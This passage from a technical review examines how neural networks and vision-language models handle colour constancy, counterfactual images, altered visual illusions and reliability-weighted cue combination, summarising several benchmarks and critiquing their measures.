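Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared a neural network with people who had done a colour-matching task in virtual reality. Ten people saw an office and ten saw a landscape with cliffs and a lake. Each person memorised a grey lizard in neutral light. The scene then appeared in neutral, blue, yellow, red or green light. After a minute to adapt, the person had to pick the same lizard out of five.

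One of the five lizards was grey. Another was coloured so that, in the new light, it sent the eye the same signal that the grey lizard had sent in neutral light, so someone who made no correction would choose it. Two more had colours between these, and someone who overcorrected would choose the fifth. The index was the distance from the no-correction colour to the person's match, divided by the distance from the no-correction colour to true grey. It equals the formula above when the match lies between those two colours, and exceeds 100% when the person overcorrects.

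The network estimates the surface colour at every pixel of an image. The researchers first trained it on computer-generated images with known surface colours. They then retrained its output stages on unaltered images of the two test scenes in all five lights. Most surfaces are close to grey, so a network can keep its average error low by washing out every colour. The researchers prevented this by penalising errors on vivid colours more heavily. To find the network's match, they averaged its estimates for each lizard and interpolated between the two lizards whose estimates were closest to grey.

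The network's constancy was nearly perfect in the unaltered scenes. The researchers then changed the lighting cues in four ways that were not included in the network's training. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from the index.

| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured surroundings to oppose the light | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |
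| Added coloured objects to oppose the light | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
| Put a leaf of unchanging colour under the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Added a bright object that stayed white | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |

People and the network both lost most of their constancy when the researchers recoloured the surroundings to oppose the light, for example by making them greener as the light became redder. Recolouring can hide the change in light. If the red part of the light doubles and every surrounding surface reflects half as much red, the surroundings look the same as before. Only the lizard looks redder, so it seems to have changed colour. The researchers opposed the shift in the scene's average colour but did not cancel it exactly at every surface, so a few clues may have remained. Even so, much of this loss was a reasonable response to misleading evidence, so not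 all of it shows a lack of robustness.

The network's 64-point loss from added objects outdoors is harder to justify, because people coped fairly well with the same objects. The figure is imprecise, though, because the network's estimates for the five lizards were so close together in this condition that tiny differences could change the index a lot. The small effect of the white object is also hard to interpret, since the object was missing from many of the images the researchers used to test the network.

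In a second experiment, 16 people saw the lizards on khaki, rose, purple or teal leaves. Fixing the leaf's colour lowered people's index mainly when the light was opposite in colour to the leaf. Indoors on a purple leaf, for instance, their index fell by 26 points in yellow light but rose by about 4 in blue. The network's averages hardly support Heidari-Gorji and colleagues' claim that it shares this pattern. Indoors, the network lost 3.9 points in opposing light and 3.1 in similar light. Outdoors, it lost 27.6 and 24.6.

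The network's average also hides large differences between lights. In Heidari-Gorji and colleagues' preprint, the network's index outdoors on an ordinary purple leaf was 110% in blue light and 33% in green. On a rose leaf in green light, it dropped from 36% to 2% when the researchers fixed the leaf's colour. Grey world, an older method that assumes every scene averages to grey, had a similar problem. Grass and trees made the outdoor average green, so the method's index was around 120% in green and yellow light and below 15% in blue and red, although its overall average looked respectable.

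Across all conditions, the network's index correlated at 0.55 with the average person's, the highest of the seven methods the researchers compared. Indoors, a simple formula based on colour differences at edges did almost as well as the network (0.77 against 0.79). The researchers also divided a measure of agreement between the network and people by the agreement among people themselves. This ratio rose from 0.76 in the preprint to 1.1 in the published version, mostly because their estimate of agreement among people fell from 0.93 to 0.63, so it is risky to read the 1.1 as better than human consistency.

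### Vision-language models

The network above does only one task, but in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 general-purpose models on 236 colour, size and shape experiments. Most of the experiments used photographs or videos, and some came from classic psychology studies. On average, the models got 72% right on shape, 59% on colour and 58% on size. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 points higher overall, but parameter count explained only 28% of the variation between models. The top scorer, OpenAI's o1, got 91%.

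The published scores are consistent with a split of 50 questions on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size, so a model's overall score depends mostly on the size questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do best on shape because simple geometric shortcuts are enough. But the shape questions may have been easier, and the study includes no human scores to help separate the two explanations. Most of the models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the averages are weak evidence of how current models perform.

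*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested whether 12 open models could recognise a material when the light or the object's shape changed. Each trial in the simplest task showed a reference object and two candidates, and the model had to choose the one made of the same material as the reference. People were right 80% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

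These totals are close, but the model did slightly better than people when the light changed (80% to 77%) and worse when the shape changed (74% to 83%). All the objects were computer-generated, and many were spheres covered in bumps or ridges, so the model may do better with ordinary shapes.

### Why a stable answer proves little

A system can also get a high constancy index by being too invariant. A black-and-white camera tested on one surface in several lights would score 1 because it ignores colour.

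In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight models name patches of colour in five simulated lights, using eleven basic colour words. The models gave a patch its most common name 68% to 85% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78%, but it called nearly every warm-coloured patch "brown". When the researchers counted only patches that a model had named correctly in daylight, seven of the eight models tied at 73%. Only two or three of the eight patches qualified for each model, so these scores are weak evidence of any difference or similarity between the models. The task itself may also be flawed. If each image showed a patch by itself, as the description suggests, the models could not tell what the light was and had no good reason to keep their answers the same.

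Asking a model about the light as well as the colours can show whether it has detected the change. Yue and colleagues rendered a standard chart of 24 colours under nine lights and asked models for the light's colour temperature, which is low for orange light and high for bluish light. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 5,500 kelvins for all 27 images, even though it had tied for the most consistent colour names. Newer closed models did better, with average errors of 715 kelvins for GPT-5.4, 978 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1,056 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

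When the researchers replaced the chart's colours with random ones, GPT-5.4's average error doubled to 1,417 kelvins, while Claude's fell to 752. They concluded that some models had been relying partly on recognising the chart. This reliance makes the results a weaker guide to how the models handle unfamiliar scenes, but it is a sensible way to estimate the light, because knowing a surface's colour lets a model work out the colour of the light falling on it.

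A model that misjudges the light might still judge surfaces well, so a wrong answer about the light doesn't show that the model lacks constancy. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did this, perhaps because people compare neighbouring surfaces without ever working out what the light is. A right answer is more informative because it shows that the model can detect the light.

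A test of constancy is more decisive when it includes surfaces that really differ, because a model biased towards answering "same" would appear to have excellent constancy if every pair matched. In another of Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues' tasks, people and models judged whether two objects were made of the same material. Qwen3.8-27B was right 68% of the time and people 63%, but the model was biased towards answering "same". Among pairs whose materials differed in roughness or metallic finish, it called 39.5% the same material even after reporting that the objects differed in both how glossy and how metallic they looked. People did so for 14% of the pairs they described that way.

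An evaluator can correct for the bias by using both kinds of pair and subtracting:

score = P("same" | same surface, different light) − P("same" | different surfaces, different light)

A perfect system scores 1. A system that always answers "same" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that guesses at random. Some of the differing surfaces should produce matching readings, as the no-correction lizard did, because a system that only compares pixels will wrongly call them the same.

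A test with many possible answers is also hard to pass by ignoring colour. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to identify which of 1,600 colour chips matched an object floating in a simulated room, a task they could hardly do without using colour. The light varied between images and often shifted the object's colour by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so a network that ignored the light would confuse them. The networks learned the task well, even for lights absent from their training, but their accuracy fell sharply as the researchers removed clues about the light from the room.

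## When the answer should change: altered objects and altered illusions

If an image editor adds a fifth leg to a picture of a dog, the correct answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" changes from four to five, while nearly everything else in the picture stays the same. Researchers call a picture of a familiar thing with an unexpected feature a counterfactual image. A system that still answers "four" is excessively invariant.

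It also matters which wrong answer the system gives. A system that counts badly might answer "three" or "six", but one that relies on its prior (what it expects before considering the picture) would answer "four". Evaluators therefore sort answers to counterfactual images into correct answers, usual answers (those right for an unaltered dog) and other errors.

Ordinary pictures cannot separate looking from recalling, because both lead to the same answer. Suppose a model counts correctly on a share v of pictures, and on the rest it recognises the animal and recalls the usual number of legs. Then

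accuracy on ordinary pictures = v + (1 − v) = 1

accuracy on counterfactual pictures = v

Models with v = 0.9 and v = 0.1 both score 100% on ordinary pictures, but they score 90% and 10%, respectively, on altered ones.

### Logos, flags and five-legged animals

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first showed the models unaltered pictures of well-known things, and every model identified and counted everything correctly. They then altered the pictures and asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table shows the average results for the six subjects that involved counting.

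| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Stripes, rings or other parts changed | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

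The seventh subject was optical illusions. The models got 78% right on the original figures and 24% right on altered ones. The paper's headline accuracy of 17% averages all seven subjects, including the original illusions. The six counting subjects alone average about 11%.

The researchers invented the grids for the study, so no model could have memorised them. The "usual answer" is the number of marks that would fit the surrounding cells. Misleading expectations can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

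The researchers also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for 100% of the original pictures but only 25% of the altered ones. The correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so part of the drop may come from a tendency to answer "yes". In another test, the models saw the original and altered animals side by side and had to judge whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time, which may also partly reflect this tendency.

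To find out what triggered the usual answers, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, for example by cutting an animal out of its scene. Accuracy on the counting questions rose from 17% to 38%, and usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. Other errors rose from about 7% to 27%, so roughly half of the answers that were no longer the usual one became correct and the rest became other miscounts. The backgrounds made the models more likely to give the usual answer, but the models often miscounted without them too.

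### Matched pairs with small counts

Models count less accurately as numbers grow, even when no prior expectation misleads them. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) therefore kept most counts small in *CounterCount*. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four, or a car with four wheels and the same car with six. The two pictures in a pair share the same viewpoint, lighting and background, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. Each question offered four numbers: the correct one, the usual one and two others.

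Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but its accuracy fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%.

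People scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. These figures are for the majority answer of 25 people per picture, all of whom had passed a short trial that included altered pictures. A typical person working alone would probably do slightly worse, and someone who had never seen such pictures might make mistakes at first. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 48 percentage points.

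The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with something removed, but for only 22–36% of pictures with something added. A missing leg leaves only a gap, which is weaker evidence against the usual count than a visible extra tail. In an ordinary photograph, a dog with three visible legs most likely has a fourth hidden behind the others, so "four" can be a sensible inference. The researchers tried to rule out hidden parts by keeping the edited regions in full view, but a model may still infer them because doing so works well on ordinary photographs.

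Accuracy also varied by subject, with the models right about 20% of altered bugs and 82% of altered houses. Insects always have six legs, whereas houses differ in their number of chimneys, so how strongly the models expect a particular count probably matters, as well as how clear the picture is. Bugs also tend to have more parts to count, which could explain some of the gap.

Newer models do better, though not reliably. On Vo and colleagues' pictures, GPT-5 reached 31%, mainly because it got 85% right on chess pieces, while Grok 4 stayed at 18%. The most recent closed models in the CounterCount study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (both released in mid-2026), scored below the best open models on altered pictures. The researchers had switched off reasoning for this comparison, so the scores may understate what these models can do with it on.

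Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one (68% versus 53%), as did the larger of two Pixtral models. In CounterCount, larger models did better than smaller ones within every open model family except Gemma-3.

### Weakening the pull of the usual answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of shifting answers towards the picture.

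| Intervention | Models | Change in accuracy | Change in usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise but leaves the parts countable, so the gain suggests that recognising the subject helps trigger the usual answer. The effect is small, perhaps because the shape of a leg can be enough to identify a bird. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference.

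Names had a larger effect in Vo and colleagues' experiments. When the question named the subject, the average accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini fell by about 5 points, and o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44% to 16%. A name may add little when the picture already makes the subject obvious. It also cannot lower a score much when the score is near zero, as both models' scores were for animals.

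The warning in the CounterCount test told models to count only what they could see. People did equally well with and without it, and the models remained more than 40 points behind them. Similar instructions raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points in the earlier study.

The reasoning test covered only four open models and a single run, so it cannot establish how much reasoning helps in general. In Vo and colleagues' study, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined. They describe the decline as overthinking, but models may also reason longer about questions that are harder for them, which would produce the same pattern. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for only 30% of questions and got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. The model chose when to use these tools, so they may not account for the whole difference.

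### Information that a model holds but does not use

A model can miss a fifth leg because its image encoder didn't capture the leg, or because later stages didn't use that information. To find out which, Vo and colleagues took a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a simple classifier on its image encoder's output. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every picture. A similar classifier on the last layer of the language model was still 89% accurate.

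So the information was still available at the end, unless the classifier had learned to detect something other than legs. The image generator made each five-legged picture by adding a leg to a picture of a normal animal, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples might have picked up faint traces of that extra edit. The researchers got similar results with plain rectangles, which could not contain such traces, but the full model also did better on those (66%).

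Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next computation, provides another kind of evidence. In CounterCount, Qwen3-VL-8B directed 35% more attention to the counted parts when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%. This is only a correlation, so Alzahrani and colleagues artificially increased attention to the counted parts, which added no new information to the picture. All 14 open models improved. But the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, so luck accounts for some of the average 3.3-point gain. For Gemma-4-31B, the gain was about five pictures out of 554.

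### Rival explanations

Poor counting cannot explain why errors cluster on the usual number, but it explains part of the low accuracy. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of normal and five-legged animals, then hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Answers giving the usual number dropped from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only to 8%. In the remaining 79% of cases, the model gave a different wrong number. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy with the same help, so the relative contributions of bias and poor counting differ between models.

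The pictures are clear enough to count from. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to point at each item it counts, counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals. Increasing the longer side of the pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised the five main models' average accuracy on all subjects only from 15% to 18%. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. When they saw it for a fifth of a second, 50% of their answers were correct and 34% were the usual number, so people also fall back on expectation after only a glimpse.

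Flaws in the generated edits are a more serious worry, because image generators have priors too. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the normal four. People reviewed the pictures and rejected bad ones. As a better safeguard, the researchers drew the flags, chess pieces, boards and grids with ordinary code, and the models failed on those as well. Models also did not do consistently better or worse on pictures from their own company's image generator.

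The format of the question matters less than one might fear. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because models tend to answer "yes". The results hardly changed when they replaced the four options with a sentence for the model to complete. In that format, accuracy fell from 90.9% on ordinary pictures to 46.8% on altered ones. An evaluator who has to use a yes/no question can ask it in two opposite forms, so that "yes" is the correct answer to only one of them.

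### Illusions whose correct answer has changed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, large circles surround one disc and small circles surround another. The discs are the same size, but people see them as different sizes. A model that outputs "the same" might have compared the discs accurately, or it might have recognised the illusion and reproduced the textbook answer, in which case it would only appear to be immune.

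Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these possibilities with a test called VI-Probe, which reverses the factor that determines the correct answer. For the Ebbinghaus figure, it keeps the surrounding circles but makes the discs actually different in size, so the correct answer becomes "different". The test covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, with ten strengths of alteration. Each picture also has a control version without the elements that cause the illusion, which for the Ebbinghaus figure leaves only the two discs.

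For each picture, the researchers asked a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same size?" and "Are they different sizes?" Let a_f and a_r be the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Polarity-Flip Consistency (PFC) is the share of pictures for which the answers are opposites, and the Template Fixation Index (TFI) is the share for which they are identical:

PFC = share with a_r = 1 − a_f

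TFI = share with a_r = a_f = 1 − PFC

A model that always answers "yes" has a PFC of 0 and a TFI of 1. Neither score measures whether the answers are correct. GPT-5 gave opposite answers for 92% of pictures, but both answers were correct for only 61%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, had a TFI of 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The illusion multiplier, R, compares how far accuracy falls with and without the elements that cause the illusion:

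R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| ÷ (|accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls| + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A value above 1 means the alteration affected accuracy more when the illusion was present. In the accuracies below, a picture counts as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
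|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.2% | 47.4% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% accuracy on illusions but behaved very differently. GPT-5 nearly always gave the answer that was correct for the original figure. It scored 4.5% on altered figures, far below chance, so it was not guessing.

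Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding the picture, Claude Opus 4.1's to competition between memory and perception, and those of the Qwen models to weak visual processing. The evidence for the GPT-5 diagnosis is fairly good, since the model did much better on altered discs when nothing surrounded them. R is a poor basis for the other diagnoses because its value is almost the same for Opus 4.1, which lost about 40 points both with and without the illusion, and Qwen3-VL-32B, which lost 62 and 65. R also ignores direction, so Haiku 4.5 gets a positive score even though it did slightly better on altered illusions than on original ones.

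Accuracy also fell sharply on the controls, which were plain shapes. This suggests that many models lean towards answering "the same" whether or not they recognise an illusion. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls dropped from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, even though a larger difference in size should be easier to see. The paper does not explain this drop, which weakens the conclusions it draws from how accuracy varies with strength.

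When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully, GPT-5 improved from 2% to 66% accuracy on altered size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But if it were simply looking more carefully, it should have stayed accurate on the originals. Its scores moved a long way towards those of a model that answers "different" to everything, which would get 0% on the originals and 100% on the altered figures. This did not happen on the controls, where GPT-5 still got every original right. Perhaps it took the instruction as a request to describe how the figure looks to a person, to whom the equal discs do look different.

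In another test, the researchers removed the shapes being compared and kept only the elements that cause the illusion. GPT-5 still answered that the two discs in the Ebbinghaus figure were the same size, although both had been removed. It should have rejected the question, but the instructions allowed only "1" for yes or "0" for no. The equivalent test for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, is harder to interpret because the arrowheads still mark out two equal distances after the lines are removed, so "yes" is a defensible answer.

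A model's results on one illusion do not reliably predict its results on others. Qwen3-VL-235B correctly judged 99% of altered Müller-Lyer figures and none of the altered Ebbinghaus figures. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) proposes editing each kind of illusion to weaken its misleading elements before the model receives it. This could improve answers for illusions that the designers anticipated, but the model would still tend to answer from recall.

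### The same picture under a different rule

Sometimes the answer should change even though the picture hasn't, because the question changes what the picture means. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) calls a model's failure to adjust in such cases semantic fixation. He showed 14 models finished positions from four board games and asked who had won or lost. In one of the games, noughts and crosses, three in a row wins under the standard rule but loses under the inverse rule, which the prompt stated just as plainly.

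The models were right 67.1% of the time under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse rules, which is barely better than guessing between two players. The boards were the same in both conditions, so poor visual perception cannot explain the difference. The gap was similar when Alam replaced the pictures with boards made of text characters.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless tags KAP and POM. Accuracy under the inverse rules rose to 63.1%, 2.3 points below accuracy under the standard rules. When the prompt explained that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The familiar meaning of winning seems to have caused most of the difficulty, rather than the logic of the reversed rule. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy under both sets of rules but left a gap of about 11 points (85.0% versus 74.1%).

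Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% under the standard rules and 76.4% under the inverse ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to score higher under the inverse rules. Alam also changed the wording and orientation of some of Vo and colleagues' altered pictures and found the same general pattern. A model can therefore perceive everything in a counterfactual image correctly and still answer wrongly because of how it connects the image to the question.

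## How systems weigh sources whose reliability changes

When a clear picture shows a dog with five legs, a system asked how many legs the dog has should answer five. In many cases, though, the picture is blurred or a caption contradicts it, and the best answer depends on how reliable each source is. Psychologists call a single source of evidence about a property, such as the number of legs, a cue. As a cue becomes less reliable, a system should give it less weight, even if the cue still points to the same answer.

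### Weighting each cue by one over its variance

Suppose a system has to estimate the length S of an object. A text indicates x₁ and an image indicates x₂. Each figure differs from the true length by a random error, and the errors follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on zero, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, a study of how people combine sight with their sense of balance, derives the best estimate from Bayes' rule. If every length is equally likely beforehand and the two errors are independent, the probability of a length S is proportional to the product of the two curves:

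P(S | x₁, x₂) ∝ exp(−(x₁ − S)² / 2σ₁²) × exp(−(x₂ − S)² / 2σ₂²)

At the most probable length, the slope of the logarithm of this product is zero:

(x₁ − S)/σ₁² + (x₂ − S)/σ₂² = 0

Solving for S gives a weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

Each cue's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the cue's variance, so researchers often use 1/σ² as the measure of reliability. The two cues' reliabilities add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1 ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is always smaller than the variance of either cue alone.

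Suppose the text indicates 10 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the image indicates 14 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Their reliabilities, calculated as 1 divided by the variance, are 1/4 and 1, so the text gets a weight of 0.2 and the image gets 0.8. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2 cm, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm. If blur then doubles the image's standard deviation to 2 cm, the weights become equal. The estimate drops to 12 cm, and its standard deviation rises to about 1.4 cm.

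The system should therefore revise its estimate by 1.2 cm, although each cue still indicates the same length as before. In Pollock's terms, the blur undercuts the image. It gives the text a larger share of the evidence, but is not itself evidence that the object is shorter.

*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* states that the rule assumes each cue is right on average and the errors are independent and Gaussian. If the image always makes objects look 1 cm too long, giving it more weight brings more of that error into the estimate. If the person who wrote the text was looking at the same blurred photograph, the errors in the text and image will be correlated, and the combined estimate will be less precise than the formula implies.

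Both cues must also concern the same object. In the example, the cues differ by 4 cm, and the expected standard deviation of that difference is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 cm, so chance could easily explain it. If the text indicated 30 cm instead, the difference would be about seven standard deviations. The formula would still produce an answer, 17.2 cm, but a much more likely explanation than chance is that one cue is faulty or describes something else. A good system would then discard a cue or report the conflict.

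### Sight and touch in people

In 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow the rule. Four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They could see it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and feel it between finger and thumb, using devices that pushed back. To make sight less reliable, the researchers scattered the dots in depth.

Participants first judged height using each sense alone. The smallest difference they could detect by touch was about 8.5%. By sight, it was about 4% with no scatter and 20% with the most. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations in the formula, so the predicted weight on sight falls from about 82% to 15% as the scatter increases.

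The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and had people compare this ridge with ordinary ones. If a ridge looks 58 mm tall, feels 52 mm tall, and seems as tall as an ordinary 57 mm ridge, the weight on sight is (57 − 52) ÷ (58 − 52), or 83%. The measured weights fell roughly as predicted, and people's judgments were more precise with both senses than with either alone. The amount of scatter varied randomly from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted their weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

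This is a demanding test because the predictions came entirely from measurements of each sense alone, so the researchers could not tune them to fit the combined results. But the experiment covered only small conflicts, which none of the four people noticed. *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli* (2024) reports that healthy people did not combine sight and touch optimally when the two came from different places. So people are a good example of reliability weighting only under suitable conditions.

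### BayesBench

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) used the same approach to test nine models. In its benchmark, BayesBench, the models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. They did the first three tasks with text alone, an image alone, and both together. In the text version of the marker task, the line was made of keyboard characters.

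To measure how well a model combined cues, the researchers divided the error of a reference combination by the model's error when given both cues. A result below 1 means the model did worse than the reference. One reference weighted the model's text-only and image-only answers by one over their variance. Variance can be misleading about reliability, because a model that always answered 0.5 would have zero variance however wrong it was. A second reference therefore corrected the answers against the true values first and also allowed for errors that the two cues share.

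GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined cues poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with an image, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the text was 400 times as reliable as the image, so the image should have had almost no influence. But when the model had both, the image still affected its answers. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed this because the model's errors were small.

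Llama-4 Maverick had smaller errors than the reference combination, which weights each cue by one over its variance. This is possible because that weighting is only the best of the weighted averages, and a model can combine cues in more complicated ways. In line with this, a flexible statistical method predicted Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average did.

The researchers also wanted to know whether models rely more on prior expectation when conditions make that sensible. In BayesBench, a model receives its earlier trials along with each new one, so it can learn which values are common. If the earlier ratios all lay between 0.1 and 0.3, a blurred pair of lines that seems to have a ratio of 0.4 probably has a slightly lower one. Ma and colleagues modelled this as

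estimate = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × current reading, where w = τₚ ÷ (τₚ + τₓ)

Here τₚ and τₓ are the reliabilities of the prior and the reading. The researchers made five changes that should each increase w: blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them more and more over a session, supplying the range of earlier values, supplying a longer history, and telling the model that its data were noisy and that it should reason like a Bayesian. The Bayesian Consistency Score adds a point when w rises or stays the same and subtracts one when it falls. A model gets no point if w exceeds 0.9, because it then gives the current reading almost no weight. With five changes and three tasks, the score runs from −15 to 15.

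GPT-5 Mini had the highest score of the nine models, about 12, even though it combined text and images poorly. The score counts only the direction of each change in w, so a model can shift its weights far too little and still get the full score. It also measures the effect of blur on image-only answers, so it cannot show whether a model shifts its reliance from the image to the text. In a separate analysis of the line-ratio task, many models did give the image less weight as it became noisier.

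Responding to context is not always an advantage. When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong range of earlier values, the models' errors generally grew.

The benchmark's human baseline is limited. People did the tasks on their own phones or computers, with only two of the variations. The strongest models' errors were similar to or smaller than people's, but Ma and colleagues give no human figures for combining cues and rely on earlier experiments, such as Ernst and Banks's, for that comparison.

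### Text that contradicts an image

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) studied choices between two answers instead of numerical estimates. They assembled 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes. Each question came with an image supporting one answer and a short text supporting the other. For example, the image might show a blue sky while the text described it as overcast and grey. Neither answer counted as correct, since the aim was to find out how four small open models choose between sources.

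The researchers varied the reliability of both sources. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words in each text with random ones. Each question appeared in all 36 combinations. As expected, blur moved the models towards the text's answer, and random words moved them towards the image's.

To explain how much the models moved, Barua and colleagues measured preferences as log-odds:

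s_J = log [P(text's answer | text, image, question) ÷ P(image's answer | text, image, question)]

A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1.1 means the text's answer is about three times as probable. The researchers took the same measurement with the text alone (s_T), with the image alone (s_V), and with only the question (π₀), which gives the model's prior preference. Subtracting the prior leaves the evidence that each source contributes: e_T = s_T − π₀ and e_V = s_V − π₀. Their rule then predicts the preference when both sources are present:

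s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

If the two sources are independent once the answer is fixed, Bayes' rule gives this formula with both weights, β_T and β_V, equal to 1. Any other weight means the model gives that source more or less influence in combination than it has alone.

The formula contains no variances because reliability already affects the size of the evidence. Suppose the two possible answers are numbers a and b, and a cue indicates x with Gaussian error. The evidence for a over b is then

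log [P(x | a) ÷ P(x | b)] = (a − b)(x − (a + b)/2) ÷ σ²

Doubling σ cuts the evidence to a quarter. A blurred image should therefore lose influence even if β_V stays the same.

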